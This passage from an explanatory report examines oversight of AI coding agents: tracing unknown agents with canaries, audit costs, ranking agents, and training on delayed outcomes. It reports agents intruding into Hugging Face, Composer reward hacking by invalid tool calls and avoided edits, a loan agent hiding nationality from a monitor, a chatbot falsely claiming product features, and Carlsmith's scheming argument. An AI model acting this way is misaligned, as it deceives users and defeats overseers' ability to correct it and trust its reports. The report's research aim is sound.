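Two cases from 2026 show how hard attribution can be outside a test. Amazon's run of outages became public in March. Press reports described an internal briefing that listed AI-assisted changes as a contributing factor, but Amazon's own statement linked only one of the outages to AI and none to AI-written code.

The two accounts may differ partly because they use different categories. If an engineer follows an AI assistant's advice and types in a command, the change is AI-assisted but involves no AI-written code. This difference in categories wouldn't explain a disagreement over how many outages involved AI in any way. Outsiders would need records of who or what proposed each change, and why it failed, to settle that disagreement.

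After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, it was hard to find out whose agents they were. The intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected and contained it, began to reconstruct what had happened, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. According to its August technical report, it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the intrusion.

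*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agents' activity was traced to OpenAI only when Hugging Face's and OpenAI's investigations connected. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI, which had the records of the evaluation. Connecting the activity to OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion, even though both companies were investigating.

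Finding the company still didn't trace the incident to a single agent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. An investigator could sensibly ask which agents started or spread the attack, but not which single agent was responsible.

### Finding the owner of an unknown agent

Chocron and colleagues propose a way for victims to find an unknown agent's owner faster. It relies on many agents sending what they read to a language model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The victim sees what the agent does but can't tell which customer's account it uses, whereas the vendor can link each request to an account but can't see what the agent does elsewhere.

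To connect the two, an authorised body such as the police or a platform's abuse team places a marker where the agent will read it. The researchers call this marker a canary, although it is also unrelated to canary releases. The procedure has four steps:

1. The authorised body secretly chooses one or more distinctive markers and puts them in content meant for the agent.
2. It notes when the agent reads that content.
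3. It sends the markers and a narrow time window to the vendor.
4. The vendor searches its logs for requests that contain enough of the markers, and identifies the matching session and account.

Suppose an outside agent floods the billing company's support desk with refund requests because its owner set it up badly. The company could include an unusual reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in a reply. If the agent passes the reply to its model, the code appears in the model vendor's log next to the owner's account. The vendor can then warn the owner or suspend the agent.

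An owner who wants to stay hidden could remove such codes or have another program rephrase every message first, so the researchers also propose semantic canaries, which use the meaning of the content as the marker. In a phone call, the marker could be an unusual combination of topic and tone. The owner can't remove it without also removing information the agent needs for its task.

Semantic canaries are less distinctive, so the vendor needs several of them to avoid accusing the wrong customer. If each canary independently appears by chance in one innocent session in ten, six of them appear together in one innocent session in a million. A large vendor might still find a few false matches in a day's logs, so searching a narrow time window is important.

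The researchers report near-perfect detection with exact codes when the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, and say that semantic canaries still work when the owner is trying to hide. But the procedure works only while the agent is active and reading content that someone else controls, so Hugging Face could have used it only during the intrusion. The vendor must also keep the relevant logs and cooperate, and the authorised body may have to ask several vendors before it finds the right one. The procedure can't trace an agent that runs its model on its owner's computers.

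A match also identifies only the account that paid for the model. The account holder may have deployed the agent for a legitimate purpose before someone else hijacked it through instructions hidden on a web page. To find out, investigators would need the agent's own records, which the vendor may not have.

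## What does oversight after the handoff cost?

The billing company pays for audits, canaries, records and rollback every month, even when nothing goes wrong, but it pays to trace an incident only after something has failed. The table shows an estimated monthly bill for the company's 2,000 changes, using invented amounts.

| Cost | Assumptions | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' time | A random sample of 299 changes, at $50 each | $14,950 |
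| Computation for automated review | All 2,000 changes, at 50 cents each | $1,000 |
| False alarms | 2% of changes, at $50 each to investigate | $2,000 |
| Storage of records | 5 megabytes per change, kept for a year at 2 cents per gigabyte a month | $2.40 |
| Slower releases | Each change is worth $5 a day and waits one extra day | $10,000 |
| Spare capacity for rollback | 100 old servers stay on for an hour after each daily release, at 50 cents an hour each | $1,500 |

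The last three rows rest on assumptions alone and depend heavily on how a company works, so it should replace them with figures from its own bills. Storing text is almost free, but saving a 10-gigabyte copy of the agent's whole machine for every change would cost $4,800 a month. Keeping the old servers on permanently would cost $36,000. Canaries and staged rollouts cause the delay, since a retrospective audit examines changes that are already live.

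Auditors' time is the largest item. Auditing all 2,000 changes by hand would cost $100,000 a month at an assumed $50 each. That pays for half an hour from someone who costs $100 an hour, which may be too little time. The Linux developers' review of 435 commits is one public comparison, but the count of 85 participants doesn't show how many hours they worked. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output.

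Researchers have measured false alarms more directly. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated reviewer at ByteDance whose comments were correct 75% of the time. At Ericsson, developers judged 96% of 206 automated findings correct, but only 69% of those important enough to fix. About a third of the findings therefore took up someone's time but weren't worth fixing. If a tool left one comment on each of the billing company's changes and a quarter of the comments were wrong, the company would have 500 false alarms a month instead of 40.

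### What automated review consumes

AI companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. To find out what drives token costs, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had AI agents review 465 merged agent PRs from 246 projects in AIDev. Four agents looked for problems with security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth tried to fix what they found. The researchers repeated the process with three models and counted the tokens. The review resembles an automated retrospective audit because the PRs had already been merged, although the agents saw each project's code as it stood in the PR.

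Before they had complete results for any PR, the researchers publicly registered their hypothesis that healthier code would need fewer tokens. They measured health with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns such as long methods and deeply nested conditions. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates the score.

The hypothesis held for all three models. In the table, the typical unhealthy PR scores 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7. The last column is calculated from the study's estimates.

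| Model | Fewer tokens per extra CodeHealth point (95% interval) | Fewer tokens for a typical healthy PR than an unhealthy one of the same size | More tokens when the number of changed lines doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.1% (3.4% to 8.6%) | 35.0%, or about 360,000 | 36% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4.8% (1.4% to 8.1%) | 28.9%, or about 134,000 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% (0.1% to 6.8%) | 21.8%, or about 91,000 | 51% |

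The token totals don't show which model is cheapest, because the models ran on systems that handle repeated text differently. The interval for Sonnet almost reaches zero. The result for Qwen is no longer statistically clear if the researchers leave out PRs where their software had to stop a stuck review agent.

The size of the pull request (PR) affected cost the most. The health of the surrounding code had a modest additional effect, mainly during the review, which used about 85% of the tokens. On unhealthy code, the agents took more turns and read more text but did not write more comments. Each comment therefore cost 30% to 42% less on a typical healthy PR than on an unhealthy one. Nobody graded the comments, so the cost of a useful one is unknown.

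Much of the apparent effect of code health may come from file length. The median file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one. When the researchers adjusted for length, the link between CodeHealth and cost disappeared for all three models. They argue that long files are partly what makes code unhealthy, so the adjustment removes some of the effect they wanted to measure. That is plausible, but they can't use their sample to separate badly organized files from files that are long for other reasons. A company could probably budget using the number of changed lines and the length of the files.

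The study reports no dollar costs. If Sonnet's saving of 91,000 tokens is 21.8% of the total for an unhealthy PR, that total is about 420,000 tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the review and fixes would cost about 42 cents, compared with $50 for the human audit.

A faulty setup can cost far more. In the study, one agent used 1.8 million input tokens in a single session because its tools could return very long lines from generated files. The researchers limited the tools to 2,000 characters per line and repeated the work on 67 PRs. The automatic fixes left the median CodeHealth score unchanged, so a company shouldn't expect them to make the next review cheaper.

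### When an audit pays for itself

An audit is worth its cost if it prevents enough harm on average. Let c be the cost of auditing one change, p the probability that the change is bad, and s the probability that the auditor spots the fault in a bad change. Let q be the probability that a spotted fault has not yet done its harm. If H is the harm that the company could still avoid, the audit pays for itself when psqH is greater than c, or:

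H > c / (psq)

With c = $50, p = 1%, s = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the threshold is:

50 / (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5) = $20,000

At $50 each, 10,000 audits would cost $500,000. They would cover 100 bad changes, and the auditors would spot 50 of the faults, 25 of them in time. Catching each of those 25 would have to save the company $20,000 on average for the audits to break even.

This favors risk-weighted audits. Suppose 20 of the company's 2,000 changes are bad, and 10 of those are among the 200 that touch invoices or payments. The fault rate is then 5% for payment changes and about 0.56% for the rest, so the threshold falls to $4,000 for payment changes and rises to $36,000 for the others. If the failed close and the credit notes cost $15,000, auditing payment changes would be worthwhile for faults of that size, but auditing changes at random would not. Payment faults are probably also more expensive than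 average, which is another reason to focus audits on them.

Automated review can lower the threshold much further, even if it misses more faults. Suppose the computation costs 50 cents per change, and the tool detects 30% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound changes. Investigating the false alarms adds about 99 cents per change, and confirming the real faults adds 15 cents. With q still at 0.5, the threshold is about $1,100. But the 30% is an average over all faults, and the tool might almost never detect faults like the rounding error.

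The formula leaves out the value of measuring the fault rate. A company that audits only payment changes never learns how often its other changes are bad, so it can't calculate the threshold for them. It should spend part of the budget on a random sample, even if those audits cost more than the harm they prevent. The formula also ignores the possibility that an audit will uncover a mistake the agent has repeated elsewhere.

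Harm can also build up gradually. If auditors find the rounding fault on the 20th, they can keep it out of the month-end close, but more than two weeks of wrong invoices have already gone out. An earlier audit would prevent more of the harm.

The result also depends heavily on the guesses for p, s and q. The threshold falls to $2,500 if all three are twice as high as assumed, and rises to $160,000 if all three are half as high. The formula is therefore better for comparing kinds of change than for setting a precise budget.

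### The same hours before the merge

The company could spend the same half hour on a more thorough review before the merge. A fault found then has not harmed anyone, so q is 1. If the reviewer also spots half of the faults, the threshold is $10,000, half the audit's. No other changes depend on the faulty code yet, so it is easier to repair. Reviewers also learn how the code works, which helps when something fails later.

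An audit does better only if sq is greater than the reviewer's chance of spotting the fault. When q is 0.5, even a perfect auditor only matches a reviewer who spots half the faults. But a reviewer may have little chance of spotting a fault that isn't visible in the change itself. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting something like the rounding fault, while an auditor who can run the closing program on real invoices has a 60% chance. The threshold is then $100,000 for the review and about $16,700 for the audit.

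Audits should also be compared with an extra half hour of review, because the first reviewer may already have caught the obvious faults. A longer review holds up the change, while teams can schedule audits for quiet periods. This matters because reviewers are already busy. Harness, which sells software delivery tools, surveyed 700 engineers and managers, and 81% said developers spent more time on code review after adopting AI tools, according to Express Computer's *AI has outpaced how engineering organisations measure developer productivity*.

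The repository studies by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues and by Xia and Miller don't settle the choice between extra review and an early audit, because neither group assigned extra review at random, and difficult changes may receive more of it. A company could run a better test by randomly assigning changes to one or the other, then comparing the harm and the hours spent.

Until such results are available, it makes sense to run checks before the merge if they don't depend on live use, such as running a fix's new tests against the old code. Audits can then focus on faults that only later evidence reveals. Amazon puts more of the effort before acceptance by requiring senior engineers to approve certain AI-assisted changes.

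### What companies report about failures and clean-up

Several companies have surveyed businesses about the problems AI-written code causes after release. The best documented survey is New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) covers a survey for Undo, which Coleman Parkes conducted, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* and Lightrun (2026) give similarly high figures.

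| Sponsor | Respondents | Main result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic | 200 US technology managers and executives | 82% had at least one "production failure" from AI code in six months | Software monitoring |
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in six months | Debugging tools |
| Qodo | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% had at least one AI-related production incident | AI code review |
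| Lightrun | 200 operations leaders in the US, UK and EU | 43% of AI-generated code needed manual debugging in production | Tools for diagnosing running software |

These figures depend on how the questions were worded, and New Relic publishes its chart titles but not its questionnaire. The 82% comes from a chart about "production challenges", which include compliance issues that may not involve any software failure. Stokel-Walker paraphrases Undo's questions, so it is unclear what respondents counted as an incident "linked" to AI.

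The figures on clean-up time are no more reliable. In New Relic's survey, 86% of respondents said senior staff were spending more time fixing code than a year earlier. The report also claims that engineers lose up to a third of their week to triaging and refactoring AI output, but it has no chart to support this. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* repeats the claim as something engineers had reported. An earlier New Relic report gives a similar figure, 33%, for time spent on all system disruptions.

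Undo's respondents estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Lightrun puts debugging, verification and troubleshooting at 38% of the week. Neither figure separates faults in AI-written code from other faults, and nobody can tell how much of the time AI added without comparable figures from before AI coding tools arrived.

A large share of companies can also report at least one incident involving AI even when AI contributes to few of their incidents. Suppose a company has 50 incidents in six months, and each independently has a 1 in 30 chance of involving AI. The chance that at least one involves AI is then about 82%, close to the survey results.

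Nobody checked whether AI had caused the incidents that respondents reported. The dispute at Amazon shows that such judgments can be uncertain even with access to internal records. Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes from the internal briefing before the meeting. Amazon blamed user error for a separate December outage that followed changes by its own AI coding tool.

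The sponsors also benefit from alarming answers. New Relic advertises its monitoring product for AI-written code alongside the results, and most of its respondents decide what software their companies buy. Law (2026), who co-founded Undo, uses its survey in *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering* to argue for better data on how programs behave while running. These interests are a reason to want the full questions and an independent check of the incidents, though they don't make the answers false.

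DORA, a Google Cloud research program on software delivery, provides a useful comparison, though Google also sells AI tools. According to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme*, DORA's 2025 report drew on nearly 5,000 professionals and linked AI use to faster delivery but less stable software. The researchers did not show that AI-written code itself causes more failures, and a larger number of changes could explain part of the instability.

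DORA's 2026 report covers the return on spending for AI tools. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) describes a drop in productivity during the first one to three months, before output rises. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), a Japanese summary, attributes the drop to the time teams need to learn, the additional code developers must check, and bottlenecks in testing and approval. DORA advises companies to budget for this period. But the extra checking may not end after three months if agents keep producing more code than people did.

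## What happens when delayed outcomes are used to select or train agents?

Cleaning up after the rounding change costs the billing company money, but the company now knows that a change it accepted on the 3rd broke the close on the 31st, and which agent wrote it. It can use that information in four ways.

| Use | What the company does after the rounding fault | Can it reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|
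| Repairing the work | Writes a follow-up fix and sends credit notes | The fix yes, the credit notes no |
| Deciding which agent may merge without review | Requires review for that agent's payment changes | Yes, though faults merged without review remain |
| Updating the agent's instructions or memory | Adds a rule to run the closing program after any change to invoices | Yes, by restoring the old text |
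| Training the model | Gives a low score to the behavior that produced the change | Only by returning to an earlier model |

One confirmed fault is enough to justify a repair. Deciding to restrict, re-instruct or retrain an agent requires predicting its future work, and one fault is weak evidence for that prediction. It also requires identifying which agent was responsible, which is often difficult.

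### Ranking two agents

Suppose the company wants to let its more reliable agent merge without review. Agents A and B each merged 12,000 changes last year, and the table shows how many turned out to be faulty.

| Kind of change | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and invoices | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |
| Everything else | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) | 87 of 11,600 (0.75%) |
| All changes | 150 of 12,000 (1.25%) | 119 of 12,000 (0.99%) |

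B has the lower fault rate overall, but A is better at both kinds of work. A looks worse because it gets most of the payment changes, which go wrong more often. If payment changes made up 10% of each agent's work, as they do across the company, A's fault rate would be 0.95% and B's 1.48%. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A company can easily cause it by giving the hardest tickets to the agent it trusts most.

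*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) found the same problem in real data, though for acceptance rather than later faults. Across five agents, projects merged 53.8% of the PRs that named a human co-author and 79.8% of the others, which made human help look harmful. The gap came from Codex, which wrote 64.9% of the PRs, had a high merge rate and rarely named a co-author. Among Devin's PRs alone, the merge rate was 33.5 percentage points higher for co-authored PRs, but the difference shrank to 1.6 points within the same projects. Co-authored Copilot PRs also lost most of their advantage in a comparison limited to PRs with several commits. Correcting for one difference between groups, such as which agent wrote the PR, may therefore not be enough.

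Task mix matters for the same reason. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that projects accepted 82% of documentation PRs but only 66% of fixes, and that fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's work, a larger share than for any other agent. When pairs of agents were compared on the same type of task, only 6 of 64 comparisons showed a statistically clear difference.

Faults are also rare, so chance can easily change a ranking. B makes about 33 payment changes a month. Even if its true fault rate is 8%, in about a quarter of months it will have at most one faulty change and seem better than A. By the formula used earlier for canaries, the company would need about 1,060 payment changes from each agent for an 80% chance of telling a 5% fault rate from an 8% one, which would take B more than two and a half years.

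Newer agents have an unfair advantage because their faults have had less time to surface. Suppose two agents both introduce faults in 4% of their changes, and half of the undiscovered faults come to light every 30 days. Faults will have been found in 3.5% of the older agent's changes after 90 days, but in only 0.8% of the newer agent's changes after 10 days. The company should watch every change for the same number of days, or use survival analysis to allow for the difference.

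The company could avoid much of this problem by assigning similar tickets to the two agents at random. But once A merges without review, its figures are no longer comparable with B's, because reviewers still catch some of B's faults before the merge. To keep comparing the two, the company would need to keep sending a random share of A's changes to review.

### Agents that update themselves

Some systems use outcomes to change an agent's instructions or memory without changing the underlying model. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026), for instance, uses immediate and delayed test results to adjust which memories a coding agent retrieves. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) finds that developers currently favor such updates because people can inspect and reverse them. It also warns that keeping an update does not show that the update helps.

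An agent may succeed after an update only because the next task is easy. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by running the old and new instructions on the same question and scoring the difference. An evaluator can still overrate the new version, perhaps because that version's reports sound more confident.

Lonkar simulated that problem in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. The proposed rule for adopting an update has five steps:

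1. Freeze the update so that nobody, including the agent, can adjust it during the test.
2. Run the old and new versions on fresh tasks and have the usual evaluator score both.
3. On a separate sample, compare the evaluator's scores with those from a more trusted procedure, such as blinded human review, to estimate how much the evaluator overrates the update.
4. Calculate a cautious lower limit for the real improvement, and require it to exceed a minimum set in advance. Also require that certain protected abilities have not become much worse than in a fixed earlier version.
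5. Check hard requirements such as permissions, then release the update as a canary.

The lower limit in step 4 is:

L = (measured improvement − sampling margin) − (measured overrating + sampling margin)

Comparing each update with a fixed earlier version prevents a slow decline. If the agent compared each update only with the previous one, it could accept a small loss every time and end up much worse.

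The simulation ran 3,000 campaigns of ten updates each, and each update was equally likely to be useful or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a useful update raised the true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. When the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, a harmful one appeared to improve the score by 0.15, above the required minimum of 0.05. A naive rule that skipped step 3 adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, while the full rule adopted none.

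For the first update in a campaign, with 20,000 observations in each sample, the margins are about 0.022 and 0.044. For a typical harmful update, the naive rule's lower limit is 0.15 − 0.022 = 0.128, so the rule adopts the update. The full rule also subtracts 0.25 and 0.044, which gives −0.166, so it rejects the update.

The naive rule's 2,997 failures probably include every campaign that contained a harmful update, because with ten updates per campaign, about three campaigns in 3,000 should contain none. The chosen parameter values made this result almost certain. When the evaluator overrated updates by only 0.10, the naive rule adopted no harmful ones either.

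The full rule's caution also made it miss useful updates when samples were smaller. With 5,000 observations per sample, it adopted only 52.6% to 76.2% of the useful updates, depending on the evaluator's bias, while the naive rule adopted all of them. With 20,000 observations, the full rule also adopted every useful update. The spread at 5,000 observations is unexplained, because under the design described, the evaluator's bias should hardly affect the share of useful updates adopted.

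The rule depends on step 3 using representative tasks. In another test, the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25 on the audit tasks but by only 0.05 on the calibration tasks. The full rule then adopted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns.

The billing company could use delayed outcomes as its trusted procedure by checking the scores given at the merge against a record of which changes needed a fix within 30 days. But in one of Lonkar's planning examples, a single test of the first update requires 67,651 calibration observations, and the company would need almost three years to merge that many changes. The requirement grows with each further update, though less conservative formulas could reduce it. The simulation shows how the statistics behave under known conditions, but it involved no real agent.

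### Training on users' reactions

Developers usually update the model itself through reinforcement learning, scoring its behavior and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours.

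In tests, Composer 1.5's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often than those of a comparison version, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long an edit had to last to count.

Composer also learned to exploit the scoring, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

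Whether an edit persists is also an imperfect measure of whether it is right. The rounding change would have counted as a success for four weeks, and code that nobody reads may last longest. Most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour, so the training mostly misses faults like the one in the rounding change. The company expects agents to take on longer tasks and is adapting its training to less frequent feedback on completed work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that developers still lack a precise way to divide credit for a final outcome among an agent's steps.

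### Why a longer wait changes the incentive

Suppose the billing company starts training its agent to minimize the number of faults found over the next 30 days. The agent could raise its score by working carefully, but it could also loosen the closing program's check on the 1st so that nobody notices the faulty invoice code it merges on the 10th. If the reward depended only on the result of the current task, the agent would gain nothing from loosening the check to help itself on later tasks.

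*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period after an action in which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences. If the reward depends on what happens a month later, the episode lasts at least a month. A model that cares only about its reward then has a reason to support any plan that would increase its reward within that month, including a plan to take control of the reward process.

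Carlsmith is more concerned about goals that extend beyond the episode. A model with such a goal might behave well in training to gain power afterwards, which he calls scheming. Training on month-long episodes doesn't directly push a model to care about later years, and it penalizes the model for giving up reward within the month to benefit those years. Even so, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at predicting and planning for distant consequences. He also has a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely to come to care about the indefinite future, but he admits he can't justify it.

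Choosing between agents can create a similar pressure even if nobody trains them on delayed outcomes. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, and developers who then keep the one that does best in the last game. This favors an agent willing to lose early games if that helps it win the last one. He expects this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from direct training.

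All of this is argument. No experiment in *Scheming AIs* trains an agent on outcomes that arrive weeks later.

### Approval by a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents for long tasks without rewarding them for later outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose each action to maximize its current reward plus all later ones:

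r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

With MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), it maximizes only the current reward plus an approval score:

r₁ + A₁

An overseer sets the approval score by judging how useful the action will be, before seeing its results. At the billing company, a reviewer could approve the agent's plan to run the closing program because running it is likely to prevent trouble at month-end. Loosening the program's check would earn a good score only if the reviewer thought loosening it was a good idea.

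The researchers compared the two kinds of training on three tasks.

| Task | What the agent learned from ordinary training | What it learned with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed | Wrote better code, judged by tests it had not seen |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary's tone | Did not use nationality |
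| Push one block into a hole under a camera, in a small grid world | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one block |

In the loan task, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, so an agent that used it could score higher. An automatic monitor penalized any mention of nationality but did not detect differences in tone. After ordinary training, the model described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, but described identical finances more negatively when the applicant was English.

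In another experiment, the researchers kept the short-term training in the loan task but based the approval score on a decision that a frozen model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to hide the nationality, this time to influence the frozen model. Short-term training therefore stopped preventing this behavior once approval depended on a result that the agent could affect.

These experiments show that MONA can prevent such tricks in small settings. The two language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the coding task the researchers first told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Whether the result extends to work that lasts for weeks is still unsettled. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by writing code that just returns the expected test answers, or from trying to persuade the overseer.

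MONA may also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn a good plan that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and would first improve monitoring for reward hacking.

Carlsmith argues that short-term rewards based on predicted long-term value are also a way to teach a model long-term goals, and that an overseer may be unable to tell exactly which goals the rewards are teaching. Approval removes the direct reward for hidden plans, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's own goals stay short-term.

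### What an agent learns if outcomes don't count

If training ignores delayed outcomes, it can reward work that only looks good at the handoff. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) showed this with chatbots that advise shoppers. When a chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the value of the customers' purchases fell, eventually becoming negative. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

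The researchers then simulated what happened after each purchase and showed the result to the evaluator before asking for a rating. This time satisfaction and real value rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that none of the products had 8K resolution. The researchers trained only small models and used a larger model in place of human evaluators, but in a separate study, human participants also made better purchases and were more satisfied.

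Outcome information made the loan agent worse and the shopping chatbot better. An important difference is that the loan agent could influence how it was scored, because its summary went directly to the model whose decision determined the agent's score. Liang and colleagues kept their simulation of the product separate from what the chatbot had said about it, so a false claim about resolution couldn't improve the simulated product. A coding agent that can edit the closing program, the alerts or the tests is more like the loan agent, because it can change the evidence its score would depend on.

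The billing company could therefore use delayed outcomes to check its training signal without using them directly as rewards. If scores at the merge rise while more changes need fixes a month later, people can investigate and change what they reward. The company would then catch a model that had learned to please reviewers, and it would not directly reward the model for keeping faults hidden until day 31. Those decisions about what to reward would still exert some of the weaker selection pressure that Carlsmith describes.

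## Which harms do these methods still miss?

A company can check its agents against delayed outcomes only if someone eventually notices those outcomes. The rounding fault was easy to notice because an accountant was waiting for the month-end figures. Other harm goes unnoticed for years, or is discovered too late to do anything about it. The table groups these misses by cause and gives the main limit of each method.

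| Why the harm escapes | Retrospective audit | Canary or staged rollout | Rollback | Provenance record | Incident tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is final before anyone detects it | Comes after the harm | Reduces the number of victims but doesn't protect the first ones | Cannot recall what has left the system | Identifies the victims but cannot help them | Can only prevent a repeat |
| No measure tracks it | Works only if auditors think to look for it | Compares only the measures that operators chose | Nobody sees a reason to use it | May hold evidence that nobody searches for | Has no failure to start from |
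| Its trigger comes late | Auditors have to guess the trigger | Ends before the trigger | Later changes and expired backups get in the way | The company may have deleted it | Engineers suspect recent changes first |
| Many acceptable changes cause it together | Each change passes on its own | Each step is too small to detect | There is no single change to reverse | Lists the changes but not their combined effect | May find only the last contribution |
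| It falls on outsiders who don't report back | Auditors mostly see the company's own data | The victims are in neither group | Nobody inside knows it is needed | Shows what the agent sent, but not what happened next | Cannot begin until someone complains |
| Someone conceals it | The author designed the change to pass | The new version can behave well during the test | Older versions may contain the fault too | The author may have made false entries | The trail may be misleading |

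### How long faults stay hidden

Late discovery is the easiest of these problems to quantify, because security researchers have measured how long vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) survive in code written by people. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. It estimated that an average of about four years passed between the commit that introduced a vulnerability and the commit that fixed it. The average was about two years for Chromium, the code base of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

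The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of a fix in the coming month is about the same for a vulnerability that is a week old as for one that is three years old. If the average lifetime is m, the share of vulnerabilities fixed within a time t is:

1 − e^(−t/m)

For an average of four years (1,461 days) and a window of 30 days, the formula gives 1 − e^(−30/1461), or about 2%. The table shows the results for the averages that Alexopoulos and colleagues found.

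| Average lifetime | Fixed within 30 days | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Chromium) | 4.0% | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| 4 years (all projects) | 2.0% | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| 7 years (OpenSSL) | 1.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% |

A team that watched each change for 90 days would therefore miss about 94% of such vulnerabilities. If the billing company's agents introduced ten a month, and these also stayed hidden for four years on average, the number of hidden vulnerabilities would eventually level off at about 480 (ten a month times 48 months).

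Two other measurements also point to long delays. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports average lifespans of 847 to 1,473 days for vulnerabilities in different collections of software packages, measured from the release of the first vulnerable version to the release of the first fixed one. Even the shortest average is more than nine times the length of a 90-day window. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for more than a year.

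The percentages in the table are approximate. Security faults that developers fix before release seldom get an entry in the public catalogue, so the true share fixed within 30 days is probably higher. But the percentages also leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, which may last longest and could make the true share lower.

Vulnerabilities also tend to be less noticeable than other faults. An accountant will eventually notice a rounding error, but a missing security check may go unnoticed until an attacker looks for it. The four-year average is therefore a reasonable guide to faults that cause no trouble in normal use, but a poor guide to faults in general.

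No equivalent figure exists for agents' code, because the agent PRs in AIDev are too recent. Studies that follow changes for 30 or 90 days can't provide one, since they compare agents and people only on faults that surface quickly. The results could differ for hidden vulnerabilities.

More frequent audits could shorten these lifetimes, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found that fuzzers, which automatically test software with large numbers of generated inputs, had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities. AI models may do better than the tools available in 2022.

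### When the trigger comes months later

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 shows how a fault that is triggered late is harder to trace and roll back, as well as harder to catch in testing. A faulty July fix had run on Microsoft 365's gateway servers for more than three months before an unusual load exposed it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), the outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

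The times in the table come from Information Age, which obtained Microsoft's preliminary report, and from El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which covers the final report.

| Time since the outage began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Engineers established that demand had not risen, and that missing servers were overloading the rest |
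| About 8 hours | They found that competing processes were blocking connections |
| 15 hours | They reversed the July change on part of the servers |
| Almost 18 hours | The service began to stabilize |
| Almost 24 hours | The active impact ended |

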